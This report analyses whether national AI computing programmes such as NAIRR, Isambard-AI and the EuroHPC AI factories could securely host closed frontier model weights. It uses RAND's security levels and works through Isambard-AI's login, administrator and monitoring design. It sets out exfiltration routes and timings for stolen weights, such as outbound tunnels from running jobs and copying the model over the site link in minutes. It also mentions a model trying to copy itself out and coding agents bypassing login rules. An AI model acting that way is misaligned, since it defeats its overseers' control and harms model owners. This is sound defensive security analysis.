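# Security of national AI research computing: could NAIRR, Isambard-AI and the EuroHPC AI factories host closed frontier models?

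## What are these programmes, and why would anyone put a closed model on them?

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States, the Isambard-AI supercomputer in the United Kingdom and the European Union's AI factories are public programmes that supply computing power for AI to researchers and companies. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and even studying one can take dozens, which is more than most university departments can buy. Governments built the programmes to close that gap, and all of them aim to give many people access. Some researchers in AI governance also want public computing facilities to hold copies of leading AI companies' secret models, so that outside scientists can study them. That would mean letting very few people near the data, which conflicts with the aim of broad access.

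### The three programmes

NAIRR is a broker that matches US researchers and teachers with computers, datasets, AI models and software that universities, federal agencies and companies contribute. It owns no supercomputer. An organisation that contributes a computer or service is called a resource provider. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the effort and launched a pilot in January 2024. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* lists 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors as partners, with more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students as users. By September 2026 the total had grown to about 900 research teams and educators, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). A team can be one professor or twenty people, so the number of individuals with access is probably much higher. NSF has also awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR Operations Center, which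 will run a common portal and coordinate the providers.

Isambard-AI is a single machine at one site, operated by the University of Bristol and funded by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is part of the AI Research Resource, a national set of AI supercomputers whose other machine is now Zenith at Cambridge, according to the government's page *AI Research Resource*. Isambard-AI opened in July 2025 with 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. Each chip combines an ordinary processor with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI work. The machine ranked 11th in the world in November 2025. A year after the opening, the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* reported close to 4,000 users and about 35 staff, which is more than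 a hundred users per employee. It also valued the chips at about £25,000 each, which comes to some £136 million in total. *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026), promised up to £2 billion for public computing until 2030 and a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource.

The AI factories are a network backed by the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a body in Luxembourg through which the EU, 38 participating states and private members buy supercomputers. A national centre, called the hosting entity, runs each machine. An AI factory combines one of these supercomputers with data, training and technical help for companies and scientists. In June 2024, the Council of the EU adopted the regulation that opened the factories to public and private users. EuroHPC JU's *High-Performance Computing* (2026) lists 19 factories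 and 13 "antennas", national offices that use a factory's supercomputer remotely, and reports that €2.6 billion has been mobilised.

Much of the AI factory network is still under construction. In January, Axner's *AI Factories Update* (2026) listed three factories tied to supercomputers that EuroHPC was already buying or installing, six that were lending out older machines until new ones arrived, and ten whose systems were yet to come. In July, Interface's *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026) found that some factories were still not operational. The largest machine, JUPITER at Jülich in Germany, ranked fifth in June on the TOP500 (2026) list of the world's supercomputers, with a speed of one exaflop/s, or a billion billion calculations per second. Axner counts 2,334 projects across all EuroHPC machines since December 2021 but gives no separate figure for the AI factories.

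### Why some research needs the weights

A language model converts text into lists of numbers and combines these, layer by layer, with billions of other numbers, called weights, that training has fixed. The result is a probability for each possible next piece of text. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge and can alter it, for instance to remove its refusals to help with hacking. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep their weights secret and sell access through an API, an interface that accepts text and returns the model's answer. Closed frontier weights are the secret weights of a leading model.

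An API is enough for plenty of research. For example, a researcher can test whether a model is biased against a religious group using only its answers to a large number of prompts. Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane estimated in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (2022) that a study of anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3 probably needed less than $100 of computing.

Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model arrives at its answers, needs more access. Suppose a team suspects that a model internally marks a statement as false even when its answer asserts it. The team would record the activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer produces, for many true and false statements and look for a pattern that separates the two. It would then erase that pattern mid-run and see whether the answers change. An API that returns only text permits neither step. Tse and colleagues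 make the same point about some alignment research, the work on getting models to behave as intended. It is harder to say how much research this limits. In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed the literature and interviewed AI researchers. They found that access often limits research, but that the access needed varies greatly between areas.

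A researcher can do this kind of work without holding the weights, provided the experiment runs where the weights are. The software NNsight and its companion service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), work this way. The researcher specifies on a laptop which activations to read or change, and the service runs those instructions on a model it already has in memory and sends back the results. NDIF uses NAIRR resources and DeltaAI, a supercomputer in Illinois, so a US public programme already supports remote research on model internals. But the models NDIF hosts are open-weight. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) lists the lack of closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude as a key limitation, and adds that their owners may want to keep the parameters secret for business or safety reasons.

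### The deposit proposal

One way to fill that gap is for the developer of a closed frontier model to give its weights to a public host, where approved outsiders would study the model and take away only their results. Anderljung and colleagues proposed an early version of this for NAIRR, and GovAI, the research organisation that published it, sent the same recommendations to the task force designing the programme. Under the proposal, NAIRR would build a platform for large models and invite companies, universities and agencies to make models available on it. Researchers would spend their NAIRR computing budgets on experiments there, including interpretability work and fine-tuning (a little extra training on new examples), through an API that gives more access than commercial ones. They would apply separately to use models with a high potential for misuse, and the host would watch for suspicious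 use.

The main argument for hosting closed models on public machines is independence. A company that hosts its own model decides who may study it, which experiments the interface allows and when access ends. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) asked policymakers for an access programme with an independent mediator. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, argues for public AI computing in general on related grounds, saying that access to major commercial models had begun to disappear overseas without warning. A public host could also put several companies' models side by side. Outsiders may be falling further behind, too. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from the summer of 2026, reported that in late June almost no outside safety researchers had access to the most powerful internal models.

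The machines would have enough capacity to host a closed frontier model. Interface notes that the AI factories' machines suit mainly mid-range models, but that limit applies to developing a model, and holding a finished one takes far less capacity. A model of one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Isambard-AI has 1,362 nodes (separate computers within the machine) with about 864 gigabytes of memory each, so three nodes could hold the model, with a little memory left over for running it. A model ten times larger would fit on 24 nodes.

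The bargain looks worse for the developer. A deposited copy is one more that could be stolen and published, and as Tse and colleagues point out, nobody can close an open-weight model again. Anderljung and colleagues expected private companies to be especially hard to persuade, and suggested offering them payment and high cybersecurity standards. They did not say how high the standards should be, but RAND, a US research institute, has since set out five security levels for weights. Companies already take part in research on public machines. The UK's AI Security Institute used Isambard-AI for a study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, and found that a few hundred corrupted documents in the training data can compromise a model. Bristol's account of the study does not mention any deposit of closed weights.

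Alternatively, the developer could build the richer API itself and keep the weights on its own systems, an option Anderljung and colleagues also allowed for. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* argues that companies will want such secure interfaces anyway, to reduce how much they have to trust their own employees. If these interfaces become common and outsiders can count on keeping their access, a deposit would offer little beyond independence.

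### One job, from login to result

Whether a public supercomputer could keep a deposited model safe depends on how the machine works. Suppose the researcher studying false statements runs that experiment on an open-weight model with a trillion weights. The job would take much the same path on most machines, though the details differ.

The researcher first logs in. Many research centres use federated identity, which lets people log in with an account from their own institution. The centre sends the researcher to their university's login page, where the university checks the password and then confirms to the centre who they are. The centre therefore holds no passwords that could leak, and someone who leaves the university loses access once the university closes their account. However, one university with careless security can become a weak point for the whole facility.

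Researchers log in to a **login node**, a computer that they can reach from outside and that many users share at once. There they write and test small programs and copy data in and out. For heavy work, they write a short script to request, say, four nodes for six hours, and submit it to the **scheduler**. This program queues everyone's jobs, checks that the project has time left in its allocation (its time-limited grant of computing time), and starts each job when enough nodes are free.

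The job runs on **compute nodes**, the computers that do the calculation, which users normally reach only through the scheduler. The nodes fetch the weights from the **shared file system**, a large store that every node can read as if it were a local disk. Isambard-AI has nearly 25 petabytes of storage, enough for more than ten thousand copies of the example model. No single node can hold the model, so each takes a share of the layers, and the activations pass from node to node over a **fast internal network**. For speed, the network hardware usually writes straight into another node's memory, bypassing the operating system. At the end, the job writes its results to the shared file system, and the researcher copies them out through the login node. The transfer of data out of a protected system like this is called egress.

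Staff use the **administrator network**, which users never see, to install software, restart nodes and look for faults. It reaches nearly everything, so an intruder there could replace the software on a node or read other people's files.

If closed weights replaced the open ones, they would be stored on the shared file system, cross the network to the nodes, and normally sit in readable form in the nodes' memory for as long as the job ran. Administrators could access them at every stage.

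Zero trust is a security approach that checks every request for access, wherever on the network it comes from. Older designs put a strong barrier around the network and treated anything inside it as safe. Under zero trust, an intruder who has reached the login node still needs authorisation for each further service. The approach works well for logins and administration, but it is much harder to apply between the compute nodes of a running job, because checking each of millions of small transfers would slow down a network the centre bought for its speed.

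### Why bare metal and shared storage make separation harder

A commercial cloud usually divides its computers into virtual machines, using software called a hypervisor to give each customer what looks like a separate computer. Supercomputing centres tend to prefer bare metal, where jobs run directly on the hardware, because the hypervisor uses some processor time and complicates direct access to the GPUs and network cards. The loss may be small on one node, but in a large training run thousands of chips stop at every step to exchange results, and all of them wait for the slowest. The scheduler may place a job on any free nodes, so every node needs the same files. Centres share storage between nodes because copying hundreds of terabytes for each job could take longer than the job itself.

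Both choices remove a barrier between users. On bare metal, the node's operating system is often all that separates one user's programs from another's. A user who exploits a serious flaw in it can take over the whole node. Inside a virtual machine, the same attack would give the attacker only that virtual machine, because the hypervisor would still isolate it from the rest of the node. An attacker who alters the firmware (the built-in software of a chip or network card) may also be able to attack the node's next user after the job ends, unless the centre checks or resets the firmware.

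Shared storage can extend a break-in on one node to other users' data. In many common set-ups, the file system relies on the node to identify the user requesting a file, so an attacker who controls one node may be able to impersonate another user and read their data. Mistakes can also expose data, since one wrong permission setting can open a project's folder to every account on the machine.

Ordinary users already ask for more separation than this. Interface interviewed five Polish AI start-ups about what they wanted from public computing, and it lists protection of intellectual property and isolation within the cluster among their requirements. A scheduler can provide some of this isolation by giving each job whole nodes, so that no other user's program runs on the same processor, but the jobs still share a network, a file system and administrators.

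## What protection would closed frontier weights need?

How much separation is enough depends on who is trying to steal the weights. A defence that stops a curious student may do nothing against a foreign intelligence service, but stronger defences cost more and slow research down. This report uses RAND's (2024) scale, which grades the protection of weights into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from leading AI companies and from government.

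### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND began by listing 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine groups. Four are familiar from ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing passwords, breaking the access control system, and going around it, such as by finding a forgotten copy on a less secure server. The other five are attacks on AI software and interfaces, covert access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical break-ins, tampering with suppliers' products, and using insiders through bribery, extortion or planted job candidates. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods. Strong defences against one group do not make up for weak defences against another, so a computing centre with excellent login security could still lose a model if an attacker bribed one administrator.

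The experts then estimated how easily five classes of attacker could carry out each attack, and RAND defined one security level for each class. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls and logs, multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, encrypted in storage and in transit; outside experts test the defences |
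| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Machines that no other organisation uses; interfaces that make copying hard; background checks |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Physically separate systems; hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption during computation |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; armed guards; nobody works alone |

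Eight of the 38 attacks are probably feasible only for the state-level attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop, which partly explains why the security measures change so much after SL3.

RAND offers the levels as a rough guide, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3. Above SL3 they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Even if a facility carried out every SL4 measure, people could therefore reasonably doubt whether it would keep a state out.

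### What SL3 would mean for a host

SL3 is the lowest level that makes sense for a deposit, because SL2 does not cover insiders. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at SL2, and a deposit makes insiders of the host's administrators and every outside researcher with an account.

Several SL3 measures are hard to reconcile with a shared supercomputer. The machines that store the weights or their encryption keys must not run less secure applications or serve other organisations. RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Some of its experts wanted far lower limits, in the low tens, while others thought such cuts unnecessary or unworkable. The security team should have at least two dozen people, or 5% of the organisation's staff if that is more, but Isambard-AI has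 about 35 staff in total.

The most important SL3 rule for research is that even authorised users may not read the weights directly, because anyone who can read them can copy them. RAND suggests three ways to let people work under that rule:

- Researchers use only interfaces that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, such as one that accepts text and returns text.
- Researchers run any code they like, on a system that strictly limits how much data comes out.
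- Researchers work freely on a computer in a closed room, with no outside connections and no electronic devices going in or out.

Much existing software for interpretability research fits none of these, as RAND points out, because it gives the user full access to the weights.

The second option seems the most practical for visiting scientists, but its data limit is tight. RAND's example limit is 1% of the size of the weights per year, or 20 gigabytes for the two-terabyte example model. However, a thief could keep only four of the sixteen bits in each weight and still have a decent model, and part of a model may be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore advises treating the weights as no more than a tenth of their actual size, which cuts the allowance to at most 2 gigabytes a year.

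If each layer of the model produces 16,000 two-byte numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), two gigabytes would hold one layer's activations for about 60,000 tokens, the length of a short novel. All the researchers would have to share those two gigabytes. The researcher looking for the pattern that marks false statements could not take the raw activations out of the protected system. But the pattern itself might be a single list of 16,000 numbers, or 32 kilobytes, so the study would still be possible if all the analysis happened inside the system.

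RAND also gives a looser example, in which up to about 50 researcher accounts each have a quota of one gigabyte a month. Together these accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, more than a complete four-bit copy of the example model. A thief with one account would need about 40 years to steal that copy, but an attacker who controlled all 50 would need ten months. A host would therefore need to limit the total as well as each person's output. Some of the experts considered output limits in general extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

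RAND's SL3 is probably best read as allowing a public host to hold the weights if it matches the developer's security and neither its staff nor its users can read them. Taken literally, SL3 rules out a deposit, since it states that "no third-party service has access to the weights." But RAND wrote its measures for developers protecting their own models, and elsewhere it allows them to store weights on a cloud provider's dedicated network. It also lists a separate organisation running the model independently among the settings that need protection. Any supplier that could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the developer. The same reading is much harder to defend at SL4, where RAND says that third parties may never have access to the weights or the protected system.

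### SL4: hardware instead of trust in software

At SL4, RAND recommends protections that no longer rely on software at the most critical points. The weights stay in a physically separate system, which can be one device or a whole data centre, and hardware, such as low-capacity cables, limits how much data can leave it. RAND suggests a total limit of perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year. This is higher than the 1% at SL3, but it covers every connection to the outside rather than only some interfaces.

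SL4 also introduces confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted until it reaches a sealed area of the processor that the machine's administrators cannot read. Disk encryption alone leaves the weights readable in memory while a job runs. The experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next major step in protecting weights. In 2024 the GPU versions were not ready for production, and they did not protect against physical attacks.

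Confidential computing also complicates interpretability research. In RAND's design, the sealed area runs only audited code and returns only the model's response, so an experiment that records activations would not work without changes. For SL5, RAND expects at least the interpretability work that needs direct access to the weights to take place on a completely isolated network, with total outgoing data limited to 50 gigabytes a month. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

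### The SL5 standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published a draft standard for reaching SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. The standard is designed to stop an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, so it adds stricter settings and guidance to controls that many organisations already use. Version 0.1 covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

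The standard divides a developer's systems into two types of zone. The SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks, although encrypted links may join its own sites. It contains the weight enclaves, the most isolated zones, which house the systems with direct access to protected weights. Each enclave stays within one building, and hardware limits how much data can flow out of it. Staff must carry larger transfers on encrypted physical media.

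An enclave runs no code by default. Each program needs testing and a cryptographic signature, which lets the machine check that nobody has changed it since approval. The standard bans interactive coding inside the enclave, but people and AI models can try new code in confined environments on the wider SL5 network.

The researcher studying false statements would find this hard to work with. Interpretability needs direct access to the weights, so the experiment would have to run in an enclave, which the researcher could not log in to from a university office. Interpretability researchers often run some code, look at the result and change a few lines, but here each change would have to go through testing and signing again.

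One option is to approve a fixed set of operations once, such as recording a layer or erasing a pattern, and let researchers send instructions that combine them. NNsight and NDIF already run experiments on open models from remote instructions. But someone could combine harmless operations into a harmful one. RAND gives the example of code that reads a single weight, which someone could run repeatedly until it had read them all. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current systems lack a mechanism to prevent it. They see promise in chips that check the order of operations, and in verifying larger blocks of code as a whole. Until something like this works, a richer research interface will need either strict output limits or a lot of human review.

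The physical rules are based on US standards for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Protected areas have no windows except where safety codes require them, no wireless devices, double-door entrances that stop one person slipping in behind another, and shielding against the faint radio signals that computers give off. Only people with the highest of five staff clearances may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The highest clearances require interviews with the applicant and referees, and top-tier staff are rescreened every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against a state and suggest that companies may need government help. A public host might have an advantage here, but only if its government extended clearances to the staff and researchers involved.

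The supply-chain rules may be the hardest to meet with an existing machine. The standard calls for AI chips that hide the weights even from the host computer, encrypt the data passing between chips and resist physical tampering. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the main processor for part of this protection, and chipmakers' security designs do not cover physical attacks. These features must be designed into the chip, so a centre cannot add them to hardware it already owns. Outside data also needs screening before it enters, because training data or prompts can carry attacks on the model, but there is no reliable way to detect such attacks yet.

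Not every closed model would need all this. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating AI research. Each organisation decides which of its models the standard covers, and might well exclude an older one.

### What developers commit to

If a developer deposited its weights, its own safety framework would matter at least as much as RAND's scale. Frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tie security to what a model can do, so two models from the same company can need different protection. In 2024 RAND found that such frameworks often defined their security levels by the attackers to be stopped, as RAND does, but had no concrete plans for security measures.

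Neither RAND's scale nor the SL5 standard binds any company. Contributors to the standard include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but they did not necessarily endorse everything in it. The Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A host would therefore have to check which level the developer's current framework requires for the particular model, and check again whenever the framework changed.

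### How much the researcher can see

Developers can also reduce the risk by giving researchers less access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The paper was published by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google.

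With black-box access, a researcher sends prompts and sees answers. Grey-box access adds limited use of the internals, such as next-token probabilities, selected activations or the ability to fine-tune the model. White-box access includes everything: weights, activations, training data and internal documents. The study of false statements falls between grey-box and white-box, because the researcher must read and change activations but does not need a copy of the weights.

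RUSI rates the risk of model theft as medium even for black-box access, because someone can train an imitation on a large number of the model's answers. It rates the risk as high once outsiders can read the model's internals, which can include the weights. If outsiders can change the internals, the risk of sabotage is also high, since they could add a hidden backdoor or remove safety controls. Hurel and colleagues call these ratings indicative, and the risk depends on the details of the access. An interface that returns one layer's activations is much safer than a folder containing the weights, although both let outsiders read internals.

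Model weights shared with approved researchers can leak without a sophisticated attacker. In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA to selected outsiders without restricting access to the underlying files, and the complete weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure.

The three access levels describe what the researcher can see, but depositing the weights also involves a host. Even if every researcher had only black-box access, the host would have the weights on its disks, and its administrators might be able to read them. RUSI's paper rates access to the computing infrastructure as a high risk for stolen credentials and for access that continues after it should have ended. It also makes the developer responsible for each safeguard, alone or jointly with the evaluator. That division of duties would need to include the public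 host.

Some secrets would remain exposed even if the weights were perfectly safe. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques behind AI models and notes that access to the weights can reveal some of them. Limiting outgoing data protects weights because they are enormous, but a design idea can fit on one page or in a visitor's memory. A developer might therefore refuse to deposit a model for commercial reasons even if it trusted the host to protect the weights.

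### Automated attackers

RAND's 2024 classes describe operations by people, but AI can now do part of the work. Hurel and colleagues cite a case, disclosed by Anthropic in August 2025, in which a criminal used its model Claude to automate finding targets, stealing login details and breaking into networks. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations, including some in government and healthcare. The case did not involve weight theft, but a computing centre also depends on logins and networks that such an attacker could probe.

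This probably makes speed more important for a host. RAND's SL3 allows seven days to install critical security updates on production systems, which may be too long if agents can search for unpatched machines around the clock. An attack could also start inside the facility, because a researcher's coding agent may use that researcher's login. The deposited model could also be an attacker. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat. They expect the defences against states to help, but their first draft contains no measures specifically for this threat.

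### Eight tests for a host

These requirements reduce to eight tests for any facility that offers to hold closed weights. At SL3, the six most likely to rule out a shared machine are separation of users, control of code, control of egress, administrator access, monitoring, and vetting with accountability. The other two, encryption and the physical site, are less likely to do so because RAND already asks for encrypted storage and guarded data centres at SL2. Their most demanding parts, encryption during computation and shielding against radio leaks, matter only at SL4 and SL5.

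Accountability requires an organisation that must report a breach to the model's owner and answer for the loss. RAND's list for developers does not cover this. The other requirements in the table come from RAND and, for SL5, also from Thiergart and colleagues.

| Test | Needed at SL3 | Added at SL4 or SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of users | Machines holding weights or keys serve no other organisation and run nothing less secure | A physically separate system (SL4); no connection to outside networks (SL5) |
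| Control of code | Researchers use certified interfaces, or run their own code only with limited output or on an isolated network | Only reviewed applications run (SL4); only tested and signed code runs in the weight enclave (SL5) |
| Control of egress | A cap on output where researchers run their own code, unless the network is isolated | Hardware caps on all connections (SL4); several people review anything that leaves the isolated network (SL5) |
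| Encryption | Strong encryption in storage and in transit | Encryption during computation (SL4) and between chips (SL5) |
| Administrator access | No permanent access; several people approve each full copy | No one or two people can reach the system without further approval (SL4); chips hide the weights from the host computer (SL5) |
| Physical site | At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route in; regular searches | No phones or laptops nearby (SL4); armed guards and shielding against radio leaks (SL5) |
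| Monitoring | Logs of all sensitive actions, automatic alerts and manual checks | Logs that hardware protects from editing; an alert for any unfamiliar traffic (SL4) |
| Vetting with accountability | Background checks, screening every six months for people with access, and an organisation that answers for a theft | Checks like those for US nuclear weapons staff (SL4); interviews with referees and restrictions on later jobs (SL5) |

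## How is Isambard-AI secured?

The team that built Isambard-AI published its security design in November 2024, when only a small first phase of the machine was running. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes three conflicting demands. Researchers across the country need easy access. Their jobs have to run at full speed on bare metal, on up to thousands of GPUs. The machine also has to meet government security rules, because its users include the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), the government body that tests advanced AI.

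Isambard-AI runs on bare metal, which made it hard to rely on virtual machines to separate users. The team therefore put most of its effort into checking who enters the system and by which route. The published design describes these checks in detail but gives much less detail on what separates users once they are inside, where a deposited model would be.

### Zones and domains

Alam and colleagues started from NIST SP 800-223, a US government guide to supercomputer security that divides a computing centre into zones. Users prove who they are in the access zone. The high-performance computing zone contains the login and compute nodes, the data storage zone contains users' files, and the management zone contains the tools for running the machine. Bristol added a security zone for logs and alerts. To get from the access zone into any other, a user needs a token, a short-lived digital pass that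 records the user's role. Only the access zone issues tokens. Nobody can reach the management zone directly from the internet or from another zone.

The zones set the rules for who may connect to what. The equipment itself occupies four domains, each with its own network:

| Domain | Location | What runs there |
|---|---|---|
| Modular data centres | Prefabricated units beside the National Composites Centre in Bristol | The supercomputers, their storage, the login nodes and the administrators' nodes |
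| Sitewide services | The National Composites Centre's own data centre | The gateway for researchers, the route for administrators, and log collection |
| Front door services | Public cloud | Identity checks, tokens and the portal for managing projects |
| Security services | Public cloud, in a separate account | Analysis of the logs and the link to an outside monitoring company |

The front door is the part most exposed to attack. It runs in the cloud, in a different building and on a different network from the supercomputer, so breaking into it does not put an intruder on the supercomputer's network. In their April 2024 slides, *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity*, Williams and Alam named reducing the "blast radius", the damage that one break-in can do, as part of the team's main focus at the time. Keeping the security services in a separate cloud account also helps limit the damage, since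 an intruder who took over the front door should still need other credentials to delete the evidence.

### How a researcher gets in

Suppose the researcher studying false statements has joined a project on Isambard-AI. They will probably connect with SSH, the standard program for typing commands on a distant computer over an encrypted link. SSH can identify people by a pair of keys, a private one that stays on the laptop and a public one that anyone may see. Many computing centres keep a list of their users' public keys, and a key on the list works until somebody removes it. Bristol uses certificates that expire instead. The login has six steps:

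1. The project's leader invites the researcher by email. Without an invitation to an active project, even a valid university account gets nobody in.
2. The researcher runs Clifton, a small program from the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), which operates the machine. Clifton opens the login page in a web browser.
3. The browser goes through MyAccessID, a European service that connects universities' login pages, to the researcher's own university, which confirms who they are.
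4. The identity broker, the program at the front door that issues tokens, checks with the portal which active projects the researcher belongs to.
5. A certificate authority, also at the front door, signs the researcher's public key. The resulting certificate lists the accounts they may use and runs out after 12 hours, according to BriCS's *Log in (SSH and Clifton)*.
6. SSH connects through a jump host, a gateway in the sitewide services, to a login node, which accepts the certificate.

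A thief who copies the keys and certificate from the laptop therefore has at most 12 hours to log in with them, unless the thief can also pass the university's login. The researcher can also work in a browser-based notebook after a similar identity check.

The jump host is the only service at the Bristol site that accepts connections directly from the internet. It contains only the software it needs to forward SSH connections, and it runs from a read-only copy, which makes it harder for an intruder to install anything lasting. Several identical jump hosts handle the connections, so staff can update one without disconnecting every user.

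A session can stay open after the 12-hour certificate that opened it expires, which weakens the limit. BriCS bans sessions that keep running after the user disconnects, and its staff may end them without warning. The login node also closes a session after 24 hours without input. BriCS has explicitly extended its ban on bypassing the certificates to AI agents. This is a practical concern because researchers use coding agents on the machine. BriCS's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends an official add-on that gives agents such as Claude information about how the system works, and warns that popular language models have given users advice that breaks BriCS's rules.

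This route has hardly changed since the paper. BriCS instructions from October 2024 already had certificates lasting 12 hours, and those from August 2026 still included the jump host. *Status of UK AI Supercomputing* (Alam, 2025) reported about 500 users in April 2025, and there were roughly eight times as many by the summer of 2026. Alam and colleagues had warned that the zones could be confusing and would become harder to manage as services and users multiplied.

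### How an administrator gets in

Administrators use separate accounts and a separate network. Alam and colleagues designed the system for about 20 administrators, all employed by the Bristol centre. Their accounts are in Amazon's cloud, AWS, and someone confirms each new administrator's identity before the account works. Administrators need a hardware key, a small physical device, to log in, so an attacker cannot get in just by tricking one of them into typing a password.

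The identity broker then grants the administrator a role for a limited time. This role lets the administrator join a private network, which runs on Tailscale software, and pass through a second gateway that researchers never use. Access to the private network is not enough to perform privileged operations, because the supercomputer has its own list of who may do so. No account has root powers (complete control) over every service or zone. An attacker who stole one administrator's login would get only that person's roles, and only until they expired.

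This partly meets RAND's SL3 requirement that nobody has permanent access to the weights. RAND also wants several people to approve each full copy, and the paper describes no such rule for users' files. Some staff are evidently still technically able to open a project's folder, even without a global root account. When a researcher leaves behind data that colleagues cannot read, the project's leader can ask BriCS to change its permissions or owner. Policy limits how staff use this access, and BriCS refuses to move or copy files for users because it says this would violate its privacy policy.

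Trust is also concentrated in the identity broker, which issues tokens to both researchers and administrators. Someone who took control of it could presumably issue their own tokens, although the supercomputer's separate list would still restrict access to the most powerful commands. That may be a reasonable risk for open research. If the machine held closed weights, RAND's rule for suppliers would require protecting the cloud-based login system about as well as the machine itself.

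### Monitoring and kill switches

Logs from the supercomputers, the sitewide services and the front door go to the centre's security services, where software searches them for signs of attack. The software also lists the programs on the centre's virtual machines to find versions with known flaws. NCC Group, a British cybersecurity company, watches for threats around the clock using an agreed, limited set of this data. The university's central IT department, not the Isambard team, runs the software that forwards logs from the jump hosts and login nodes, which should make it harder for a dishonest administrator on the team to hide what they did.

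People outside the team can also cut off access in an emergency. Alam and colleagues describe kill switches for the researchers' gateway, the administrators' private network and the web connections. Whoever holds the gateway switch can disconnect one suspicious user or everyone without waiting for the Isambard team. Alam and colleagues do not say who that is. In the earlier plan by Williams and Alam, the logs would go to the university's security system, which would control the network kill switch.

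All three switches cut the connections people use to get in. A job already running on the compute nodes does not need its owner to stay logged in, and it can probably make outbound connections. BriCS refers users to instructions for starting a tunnel from inside a job to reach a code editor on a compute node. It also explains how to avoid the limits that Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, puts on traffic from a shared internet address. Researchers need such connections to download open models and datasets, but a thief could use them to send weights out.

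In April 2024, the site's link to Janet, the UK's academic network, could carry 20 gigabits a second, and Williams and Alam expected a future link of 200. Using the whole 20-gigabit link, a thief could copy out the two-terabyte example model in about 13 minutes. A real theft would take longer because other users share the link, but a monitoring company might still have only an hour or two to notice and react.

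The collected logs include network and storage use, so a very large transfer might show up in them. Alam and colleagues do not describe an alert for such a transfer, and their design includes no standing cap on outgoing data. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* allow the centre to stop a program or slow down a transfer when it needs to protect the system or other users. But under BriCS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the centre secures the infrastructure while users monitor their own data and applications, so a project would be responsible for noticing if its own careless settings leaked its files.

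### What separates users inside the machine

Alam and colleagues listed encryption and multi-tenancy (keeping users apart on shared equipment) as unfinished work on the supercomputer itself. They write that all data flowing through their design is encrypted, but also that encryption is not yet as common in supercomputers' fast networks and parallel file systems. A parallel file system is a shared system that spreads each file over many storage servers, and encrypting all that traffic can slow it down or break functions.

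The paper most likely means that in 2024 logins and connections to the site were encrypted, but data often moved between the nodes and the storage unencrypted. It does not say whether the disks were encrypted. Encryption in transit and encryption on disk are both SL2 measures, so a developer would want a clear answer on both before discussing anything more advanced.

The user documentation only partly describes how the centre separates users. Under BriCS's *Acceptable Use Policy*, each person gets a different user ID, with separate permissions, for every project they join. Users cannot run commands as root or see other people's jobs. The machine's two phases, with 42 and 1,320 nodes, are physically separate and have separate storage.

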